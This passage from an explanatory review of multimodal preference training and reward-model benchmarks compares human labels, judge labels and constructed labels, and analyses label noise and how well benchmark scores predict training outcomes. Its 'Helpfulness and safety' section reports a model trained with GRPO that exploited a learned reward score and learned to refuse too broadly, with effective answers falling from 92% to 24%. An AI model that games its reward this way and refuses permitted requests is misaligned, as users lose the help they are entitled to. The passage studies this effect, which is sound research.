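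They also kept POVID's prompts but replaced its edited answers with new responses, which LLaVA 1.6-7B wrote during training and a 34-billion-parameter version ranked. On LLaVA-Bench, these judge labels did better than POVID's constructed ones, 82.6 against 78.6. On POPE, the constructed labels did better, 88.1% against 86.5%, and the judge labels had almost no effect. Mixing the two kept most of both gains, with 82.8 on LLaVA-Bench and 88.0% on POPE.

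### How much depends on the method and the starting model?

*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of released models on the same benchmarks. The model trained on human corrections started from a different and larger base model, so the results do not by themselves rank the datasets. The table shows the share of responses with a hallucination before and after preference training.

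| Base model | Preference data | Size | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin-13B | RLHF-V (human corrections) | 1,400 | 53.0% → 8.5% | 66.7% → 56.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLAIF-V (a model checks each claim) | 74,800 | 56.5% → 9.9% | 56.2% → 39.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | OPA-DPO (feedback from a model) | 4,800 | 56.5% → 6.1% | 56.2% → 46.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POVID (constructed) | 17,000 | 56.5% → 35.9% | 56.2% → 56.2% |

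On Object HalBench, 1,400 human corrections reduced hallucination about as much as 74,800 automatic pairs. OPA-DPO's 4,800 automatic examples also brought the rate down to 6.1%, so a small dataset can work without human labels. On MMHal-Bench, RLAIF-V led to 16 fewer hallucinated answers out of 96, and RLHF-V to 10 fewer. Model size, training method and number of pairs all differ between these rows, and any of them could explain a gap of that size.

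Liu and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the labels stayed the same and only the loss changed. A multimodal model described each image, and DeepSeek-V3, a language model, compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with that description. It then wrote one response from the claims that fitted the description and another from the claims that did not. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the resulting 21,400 pairs in three ways:

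- Ordinary DPO reached 71.3% accuracy on AMBER, a test of objects, their attributes and their relations, and hallucinated in 49.0% of its MMHal-Bench answers.
- mDPO, which also teaches the model that a good response fits the original image better than an altered one, reached 80.6% and 50.0%.
- Their own method, SymMPO, takes two similar images and uses the good response for each as the rejected response for the other. It reached 82.6% and 42.7%.

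Changing the loss therefore improved AMBER results by up to 11 points without any new labels for the original pairs. On Object HalBench, however, ordinary DPO had the lowest hallucination rate, 12.9% against 19.5% for SymMPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that the automatic descriptions missed small visual details and so introduced errors into the pairs.

Newer models may also have less to gain. When Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary DPO to Qwen2.5-VL in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell only from 40.7% to 38.5%. In the same paper, DPO raised LLaVA-1.5's share from 54.7% to 58.1%, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiment it cut LLaVA-1.5's rate on Object HalBench from 56.5% to 12.9%. The base model and the basic method were the same, so the pairs, the training settings or the scoring must explain the difference. A published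 gain from DPO on LLaVA-1.5 is therefore a poor guide to how a set of labels would affect a current model.

### Helpfulness and safety

Human labels don't guarantee a helpful model either. In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (October 2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL on 39,369 human-labelled pairs, 30,000 about helpfulness and 9,369 about safety. The safety pairs came from BeaverTails-V, a dataset of responses to risky requests with images. The researchers used the same pairs with several training methods, including DPO and two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. SIUO tests models on requests whose text and image are risky only in combination. It scores whether an answer is safe, whether it is effective, and whether it is both.

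| Training method | MM-SafetyBench, safe | SIUO, safe | SIUO, effective | SIUO, both | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 43.7% | 92.2% | 40.7% | 114.0 |
| DPO | 61.1% | 47.9% | 83.2% | 37.2% | 113.7 |
| PPO | 61.5% | 50.3% | 88.0% | 43.1% | 114.1 |
| GRPO | 74.7% | 70.7% | 24.0% | 9.6% | 117.5 |
| PrefMind | 62.1% | 50.3% | 89.2% | 43.7% | 121.0 |

GRPO made the model much safer by the benchmark's measure, but the share of effective answers on SIUO fell from 92% to 24%. Zou and colleagues suggest that the model learned to refuse too broadly. The human labels were the same in every row, so the drop came from how the training used them. GRPO maximises a numerical score, and a score learned from preference pairs is easier to exploit than one based on matching a reference answer.

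PrefMind, the researchers' own method, uses the human label almost as a reference answer. Two copies of the model discuss which response people preferred, and each judgement earns +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, with further adjustments for helping or misleading the other copy. When both end up right, one copy writes an improved version of the preferred response, and the other compares it with the original. PrefMind raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average across eight measures of its answers from 70.9 to 73.3, compared with 72.0 for PPO. PPO and GRPO produced models that predicted human preferences better but answered worse, another sign that skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at the other. With the 2-billion-parameter model, however, DPO and GRPO had higher averages than PrefMind.

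GPT-4.1 scored the open-ended answers in this study, so a model trained on human preferences was still graded on another model's preferences. The study also did not relabel the same pairs automatically, which would have shown whether the human labels were worth their cost.

Judge labels can also improve safety. Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on only the risky requests in VLFeedback, using GPT-4V's ratings as labels. The model's average safety score on the RTVLM benchmark rose from 5.71 to 7.19, and its score for resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards rose from 2.14 to 5.31. Its perception score on MME hardly changed. Training on all of VLFeedback made no clear difference to safety, because few of its pairs concerned safety.

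On the same benchmark, LLaVA-RLHF scored 5.28, lower than the 6.26 of the model it started from. Its preference labels came from people who were instructed to prioritize avoiding hallucination. For this purpose, safety labels from a judge were more useful than human labels focused on hallucination.

### Would random labels do as well?

A policy can improve after preference training for reasons unrelated to the labels. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues tested this by including pairs with no meaningful label. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model wrote several responses to each of 2,000 prompts, half of them requests for captions and half questions with reference answers. The researchers then made three sets of pairs from its responses:

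- For the verified pairs, a program chose a response that passed a check over one that failed. It checked captions for absent objects and other answers against the reference.
- For the scorer-picked pairs, a reward model trained on edited captions supplied its highest-scoring response as chosen and its lowest-scoring one as rejected.
- For the random pairs, the researchers drew two responses and labelled one as chosen by chance.

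They trained the model on each set with one round of DPO and had it caption 500 photographs.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Captions with a hallucinated object | Object mentions that are hallucinated | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.6% | 8.3% | 245 |
| Random | 1,999 | 41.2% | 8.2% | 245 |
| Verified | 3,462 | 41.4% | 7.3% | 242 |
| Scorer-picked | 2,000 | 39.0% | 7.9% | 228 |

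By the first measure, random labels did as well as verified ones and gained 3.4 points, compared with 5.6 for scorer-picked pairs. The gain from random pairs suggests that the labels don't account for the whole improvement.

In theory, random labels should teach nothing. If each response is equally likely to be the chosen one, and m is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, the average loss is

½ × [−log σ(m)] + ½ × [−log σ(−m)].

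This is lowest at m = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 0.81 at m = 1. The policy starts at m = 0, so on average training does not push it away from that value. The drop from 44.6% to 41.2% must therefore be either a side effect of further training on a limited set of pairs or chance.

These differences may well be due to chance. The drop is 17 captions out of 500, and the gap between random and scorer-picked pairs is 11, or 2.2 percentage points. For two independent samples of 500 captions, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points. Testing every model on the same photographs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the gap is still weak evidence that the scorer's labels helped.

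Caption length further complicates the result, because the scorer-picked pairs made captions 7% shorter, and a shorter caption has fewer chances to include an absent object. The share of object mentions that are hallucinated doesn't fall just because a caption is shorter. The random pairs had almost no effect on that share, while the verified pairs cut it by about an eighth. The labels may well have helped reduce it, although the same kind of check supplied both the caption labels and the test score.

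The experiment also used only a single round of training, and the loss barely moved from its starting value of 0.69. Both responses in each pair came from the same model, so many pairs probably differed little in quality, and the model could have learned little from them even with perfect labels. None of the labels came from people. The result therefore can't show that labels are unimportant in general, or that human labels would have done no better than random ones.

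Labels mattered much more in VLFeedback, where responses to the same prompt came from several models of very different quality. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4V's ratings with a rule that always chose the longest response. Qwen-VL-Chat's perception score on MME fell to 1,334, below its starting point, whereas training with the ratings had raised it. Always choosing GPT-4V's own response was even worse, as described earlier. Because both rules are wrong systematically rather than randomly, these results show how much harm bad labels can do, but not how much of the gain from good labels would remain if the labels were shuffled.

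Even with good labels, training on preference pairs did not always work better than imitating responses directly. Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat to imitate GPT-4V's responses from VLFeedback, and it scored 1,583 on MME perception and 50.7 on MM-Vet, slightly higher than the 1,540 and 49.9 from preference training. But imitation lowered its scores on two reasoning benchmarks, MathVista and MMMU, while preference training raised them.

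The comparisons between RLHF-V and automatic datasets measure improvement over the untrained model. Training the same model on the same responses with shuffled labels would show how much of each gain comes from the labels.

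## Can automatic labels replace human ones in testing reward models?

Much of the testing of reward models already relies on automatic labels. The main multimodal reward benchmarks combine human judgements with labels from answer keys, edited responses or judge models, and researchers often report a reward model's agreement with all these labels as one overall score. That score is useful only if the labels are accurate and a reward model that agrees with them also picks better answers or trains a better policy.

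### Where the test labels come from

Multimodal RewardBench has 5,211 pairs, and the source of the label depends on the category.

| Category | Pairs | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | Votes of three annotators |
| General preference | 654 | Votes of three annotators |
| Knowledge | 630 | Reference answer, then an expert check of the reasoning |
| Mathematics | 514 | Reference answer, then an expert check of the reasoning |
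| Coding | 582 | Existing correct code |
| Safety | 1,008 | Recorded answer, or a fixed rule |
| Short questions about images | 1,200 | Recorded answer |

Human votes determine the preference labels for 1,277 pairs, about a quarter of the total. Reference answers plus an expert check determine 1,144, and existing answers alone determine 2,790, more than half. The experts read only the responses with correct answers, so the answer key alone determines which responses count as wrong. Licensing prevented Yasunaga and colleagues from releasing the 500 pairs about hateful memes, and later studies use the other 4,711.

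For the 508 questions about social bias, the fixed rule is that "unclear" is always the right answer. As described earlier, a preference for short or long answers can determine the result on these questions. LLaVA-1.5-13B scores 20.1% on these pairs and GPT-5.2 scores 99.8%. That 79.7-point gap changes overall accuracy on the released pairs by 8.6 points.

VL-RewardBench reuses several kinds of labels. Its 932 general and hallucination pairs come from VLFeedback (judge labels), WildVision (users' votes), POVID (constructed labels), RLAIF-V (a model's checks of single claims) and RLHF-V (human corrections). According to *VL-RewardBench*, the researchers selected difficult pairs by having four small models judge each candidate three times and keeping the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong. Three of the researchers then checked the labels, two more reviewed what was left, and together they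 discarded three-quarters of the pairs. They kept a similar share of the reasoning pairs, 318 of 1,204, after comparing GPT-4o's draft labels with the reference answers.

The human check matters more after this kind of selection than it would in a random sample, because a model is counted as wrong whenever it disagrees with the label, even if the label itself is wrong. Suppose that 5% of the original labels were wrong, and that all four models disagreed with 60% of those but only 10% of the correct ones. Then 24% of the selected pairs would have wrong labels.

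The selection of pairs also affects how to interpret the scores. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 19.1% on the hallucination pairs, far below chance, but it was one of the four small models whose mistakes determined which pairs were included. Gemini models scored above 95% on pairs drawn at random with the same mix of tasks, while the best Gemini model scored 67.2% on the final benchmark.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers models that produce images as well as text, with 1,000 response pairs for each of four tasks. Human votes supply the labels for generating images, editing images and writing illustrated answers. Three annotators rated each pair on a seven-point scale without knowing which models had made the outputs. For the fourth task, reasoning about images, the chosen response must match the reference answer and contain reasoning that all three annotators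 accept. The rejected response either has a wrong answer or has the right answer but reasoning that all three consider seriously flawed. Pairs with two right answers test whether a reward model detects bad reasoning, which can't be tested with labels based only on whether the answer is correct.

To select pairs for the first three tasks, the researchers had nine judge models compare each pair in both orders, and dropped the pairs on which at least 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed. They then dropped about half of the remaining pairs because the human ratings were too far apart or too close to neutral. Annotators agree on 95.6% of the pairs that are left, while Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge tested, gets 75% to 80% right across the whole benchmark. The gap would probably be smaller on a random sample, because the filtering removed pairs that were easy for models and pairs that were hard for people.

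Other multimodal benchmarks also use automatic labels. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes VLRMBench, in which people verify AI annotations, and SVIP, which converts a chain of reasoning into a program and labels each step automatically.

### What each kind of label tests

A reward model can do well on one kind of label and badly on another. The table shows the accuracy Zhang and colleagues report on four categories of Multimodal RewardBench. BaseReward is a trained reward model, and the others are general models used as judges.

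| Model | General correctness (votes) | General preference (votes) | Knowledge (answers and experts) | Mathematics (answers and experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.4% | 60.7% | 78.1% | 76.3% |
| BaseReward | 65.7% | 65.0% | 70.6% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 60.0% | 68.4% | 61.2% | 56.3% |

GPT-5.2 is 20.7 points better at picking the correct mathematical answer than at predicting which of two equally correct answers people prefer. The gap is 15.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 17.7 for BaseReward. Llama 3.2 90B, a much older model than GPT-5.2, is better at predicting preferences than at mathematics. It trails GPT-5.2 by 22 points on mathematics but leads it by 11 on human preference, a lead too large for chance to explain on 654 pairs. A test made only of checked answers would therefore rank GPT-5.2 far ahead of Llama 3.2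 90B, but GPT-5.2 would come last of the four models on a test made only of preference votes.

The columns differ in the type of task as well as the type of label. The voted pairs are mostly long descriptions and open requests, and the checked pairs are exam and mathematics questions. GPT-5.2 also does poorly on general correctness, where one response contains a major error and the other does not, so taste can't fully explain the gap. Careless voting can't fully explain it either, because Zhang and colleagues' own reward model agrees with 79.5% of the general correctness labels, which would be unlikely if many more than a fifth of them were random mistakes. The likelier explanation is that a judge can solve a mathematics problem and compare the answers, but has to check a long description against the image detail by detail.

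Results from Multimodal RewardBench 2 support that explanation. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, agrees with human votes on 66% to 68% of the pairs in the three image-making tasks but gets only 53.0% of the reasoning pairs right. Knowing the answer doesn't help a judge choose between two responses that both give it. Hu and colleagues also found that judges tend to favour reasoning that includes images. The judges' accuracy was 28 to 49 percentage points higher when annotators had preferred the response with images than when they had preferred the text-only one.

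### How wrong labels change a score

Wrong test labels lower the score of a good judge. If a judge picks the better response with probability a, and a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random, the judge agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

A judge that is right 90% of the time, tested on labels with 10% random errors, scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A perfect judge scores 90%. If the error rate is known, the formula can be reversed to recover the true accuracy:

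a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

With the numbers above, (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 gives 90% again. But benchmarks rarely publish their labels' error rate, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 82% reflects a poor judge or poor labels.

Random errors also pull scores closer together. A second judge that is right 85% of the time would score 78%, so a real difference of 5 points shrinks to 4. The order stays the same on average, but detecting the difference takes about 1.6 times as many pairs. This is a problem for small test sets. A score of 82% on 170 pairs, the size of MM-RLHF-RewardBench, has a standard error of about 3 points.

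When labelling errors follow a pattern, a judge that shares the labeller's bias can score higher than a more accurate one. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong because the labeller preferred long answers, and that a judge shares that preference. It picks the wrong response in every mislabelled pair and is right on 90% of the others. Its true accuracy is 81%, but its score is 81% + 10% = 91%. A better judge, right on 90% of both the mislabelled and the correctly labelled pairs, scores 82%, and even a perfect judge scores only 90%.

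### When judges label the test for other judges

Shared bias is most likely when a model supplies the labels. If GPT-4o writes the labels and is then tested on them, its mistakes count as correct answers. Models from the same developer, or trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, benefit in the same way to a lesser degree. The score measures agreement with the labeller, so a better judge would lose points wherever it disagreed.

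VL-RewardBench has a mild form of this problem. GPT-4o drafted the labels for the reasoning pairs and wrote some of the responses. It also scored highest on those pairs among the 16 models in the original evaluation, with 70.5% against 64.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-4o on the hallucination and general pairs, which GPT-4o had not labelled for the benchmark. GPT-4o may simply have been better at reasoning. The researchers also checked its labels against reference answers, which should have removed factual mistakes. This check helps less when both answers are correct and the label depends on which response's reasoning looks more complete.

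*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a recent text-only benchmark, relies more heavily on AI judges. It tests whether reward models can compare long research reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-mini scored the reports using detailed criteria, and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI provided a second opinion on some of them. Annotators with doctoral training then removed cases where their assessment completely contradicted the AI scores. The three best judges on the benchmark's 160 pairs were GPT-4.1 (91.9%), Moonshot's Kimi K2 (87.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (81.9%), which come from the same three companies as the labelling models.

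That pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the next model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, by a single pair, and GPT-4.1 did much worse than the Qwen models when it had to pick the best of three reports. Liu, Zhong and colleagues also chose the labelling models for their good agreement with experts, and they used models because having experts read hundreds of long reports would be very expensive. But a human check that removes only complete contradictions does not remove any moderate bias that the labelling models share with the judges being tested.

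Human labels can be circular too. In the equal-size comparison of training datasets, a reward model trained on one project's human labels did best on that project's own benchmark. A reference answer avoids both problems if people established it independently of the models being tested.

### Does a higher score mean a more useful reward model?

The evidence is encouraging for judge models that write out a verdict. In the *VL-RewardBench* study, two policies each wrote eight responses to every MMMU-Pro question, and six judges picked the best ones. Judges with higher benchmark accuracy produced larger gains, with a correlation of 0.946 for one policy and 0.914 for the other. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Hu and colleagues also report strong correlations between scores on their benchmark and best-of-N results on four other test sets.

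The correlations are based on only six judges, and a standard calculation gives the lower of the two a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.99. MMMU-Pro is also one of the two sources of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs, so the benchmark and the practical test share some material. A judge that can answer MMMU-Pro questions itself has an advantage in both.

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, Li and colleagues found no such relation for their reward models, which add a single layer of weights to a frozen model. Two of them tied on Multimodal RewardBench, but one scored 6.4 points higher on the hallucination questions in VL-RewardBench and lower on reasoning, 56.8% to 63.4%. Their equal scores on the first benchmark could not have predicted either difference.

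Benchmark rank also failed to predict which reward model made the better choices. An 8-billion-parameter version scored higher than a 2-billion-parameter one on VL-RewardBench, 68.2% to 66.9%. Li and colleagues then had both choose among 16 answers to each of 500 hard questions about photographs. The larger reward model chose correctly more often when the answers came from a small policy (76.2% to 74.2%), but less often when they came from a larger policy (74.0% to 77.6%).

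The clearest split came from a reward model trained on the policy's own errors, the 3,462 verified pairs described earlier. The table compares this model with the 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on edited captions. The last column averages over four sets of 500 captions, with each caption chosen from 16.

| How the caption was chosen | VL-RewardBench | Captions that mention an absent object |
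|---|---|---|
| No choice: the policy's most likely caption | – | 37.1% |
| Reward model trained on edited captions | 68.2% | 39.7% |
| Reward model trained on the policy's checked errors | 61.5% | 32.1% |
| Best possible choice | – | 7.7% |

The reward model with the lower benchmark score reduced caption hallucination by 5.1 points, while the one with the higher score increased it slightly. The 5.1-point reduction was only about a sixth of the possible improvement.

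Li and colleagues used the same metric, CHAIR, to make the caption labels and to measure the gain, so the result shows that the model mentions fewer absent objects of the kinds on COCO's list, but not that it is more accurate in general. They also trained a version without any pairs from one of their two captioning tasks, and it still cut hallucination on that task by 4.1 points. This rules out memorised prompts as the explanation, but CHAIR was still used for both labelling and measurement. They say that an independent test, such as POPE, would be needed to show a broader gain in accuracy.

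### Why the two findings can both hold

The two comparisons cover different ranges of ability. The 16 judges in the original VL-RewardBench evaluation scored between 28% and 67%. Across that range, a stronger model is likely to be better at almost everything, including picking answers. Li and colleagues compare benchmark scores with caption choices for three reward models, which scored between 61.5% and 68.2%. When scores differ by less than 7 points, what each model learned to notice matters more than overall ability.

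Benchmark pairs also differ from the pairs a reward model compares in best-of-N selection. A benchmark pair often contains responses from two different models, and the researchers have selected it because the difference is clear to people. In best-of-N, all the candidates come from one policy, so they may share its habits and differ in small ways. Hu and colleagues found that judges agreed with people up to 12 points more often when the two responses came from different models. Training a reward model on the policy's own errors gives it more examples of the comparisons it will make in use and fewer of other kinds. Li and colleagues drew 70% of those pairs from questions with reference answers, so their reward model got little training on most of what VL-RewardBench covers.

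How a reward model is used also matters. Zhang and colleagues used three reward models both to choose the best of four responses and to label pairs for DPO. The best-of-4 column gives the average gain across three policies and three test sets, and the DPO column gives the gain on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a set of open questions.

| Reward model | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Best-of-4 gain | DPO gain |
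|---|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 65.8% | 71.2% | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1% | 65.9% | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 83.5% | 89.4% | 9.0 | 5.9 |

DT2IT-MRM is best on every measure, so using any of the benchmarks would have led to the right choice. The order of the other two models varies. Skywork-VL Reward is ahead on VL-RewardBench and at choosing responses, while IXC-2.5-Reward is ahead on MM-RLHF-RewardBench and produced the better policy, which also scored higher on the two other DPO test sets. Three reward models are too few to show that human-labelled benchmarks predict training results better, but these results do show that a reward model that is better at choosing responses isn't guaranteed to be better for training.

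### Human votes against answer keys as predictors

No multimodal study has directly tested whether human preference labels or correctness labels better predict training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) did so for text with a two-part benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part consists of 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, science and coding, and 32 responses to each prompt from the same model. The researchers left out most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, partly to avoid lucky guesses.

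They then tested nine reward models in training. Each scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and its scores determined the chosen and rejected responses. The researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of pairs. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena with three untrained Llama models and collected 12,190 votes. The best of the nine had a rating of 1,216, the worst 1,172 and the untrained starting model 1,178. On the usual scale for such ratings, users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine trained models were rated slightly below the starting model, but those differences were within the margin of error.

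Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the final ratings, and the benchmark as a whole reached a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on checked answers also predicted the ratings, but less well, and mathematics was the most informative subject. Getting individual pairs right mattered more than ranking the 20 chatbots correctly overall, which had almost no relation to a reward model's value in training. A reward model's results in its weakest categories also predicted the ratings better than its average did, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weak spot.

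The comparison favoured human votes because votes on the same website also measured the outcome, and most of the training prompts came from that site too. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for the style of the answers, the human-vote test became slightly less predictive, while the correctness test predicted as well as before. Part of the advantage of human votes therefore came from voters' shared taste in style. That taste is part of the goal for a developer who wants users to like the answers, but a distraction for one who wants correct answers.

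Scores on RewardBench, an earlier text benchmark with hand-checked labels, were negatively correlated with the final ratings. The researchers had picked reward models that already did well on it, so the range of scores was again narrow. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a similar result for that benchmark's successor with another training method. In reinforcement learning, its scores gave a rough indication of how weak reward models would perform, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies. Benchmarks with either kind of label are better at ruling out poor reward models than at choosing among decent ones. Li and colleagues recommend testing a reward model on samples from the policy it will be used with.

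### Disputed scores

Good labels don't help if researchers run the test incorrectly or calculate the score in different ways. The largest dispute concerns R1-Reward, whose original evaluation always put the chosen response first. Its published average over the three VL-RewardBench categories was 71.4%, but Zhang and colleagues measured 46.6% with the released model. They attribute the gap to the fixed order and to unreliable code for reading the verdicts. *MSRL* still listed the published figure in March 2026. Hu and colleagues avoid the ordering problem by testing every pair in both orders, so that a judge that always picks the first response scores exactly 50%.

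The mismatch in BaseReward's published VL-RewardBench scores, described earlier, affects which model ranks first. DT2IT-MRM scores 83.5%, which is ahead of BaseReward if BaseReward's reported overall accuracy of 82.2% is right, but behind it if the category scores are right, since they imply 86.1%. The category scores do match the published plain average of 80.9%, the second measure Zhang, Yang and colleagues define for the benchmark. The DT2IT-MRM team raised the objection and has an interest in the outcome.

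Some scores differ because of how they were calculated, not because of a mistake in the testing. GPT-4o has three overall scores on Multimodal RewardBench from the same set of judgements: 71.5% on all 5,211 pairs, 72.8% on the released pairs, and 70.8% as a plain average of the seven released categories. Zhang and colleagues' table uses the plain average for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but the share of all pairs for GPT-5.2 and their own model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises from 71.9% to 73.6% when it is calculated the same way as GPT-5.2's, which halves the gap between the two models.
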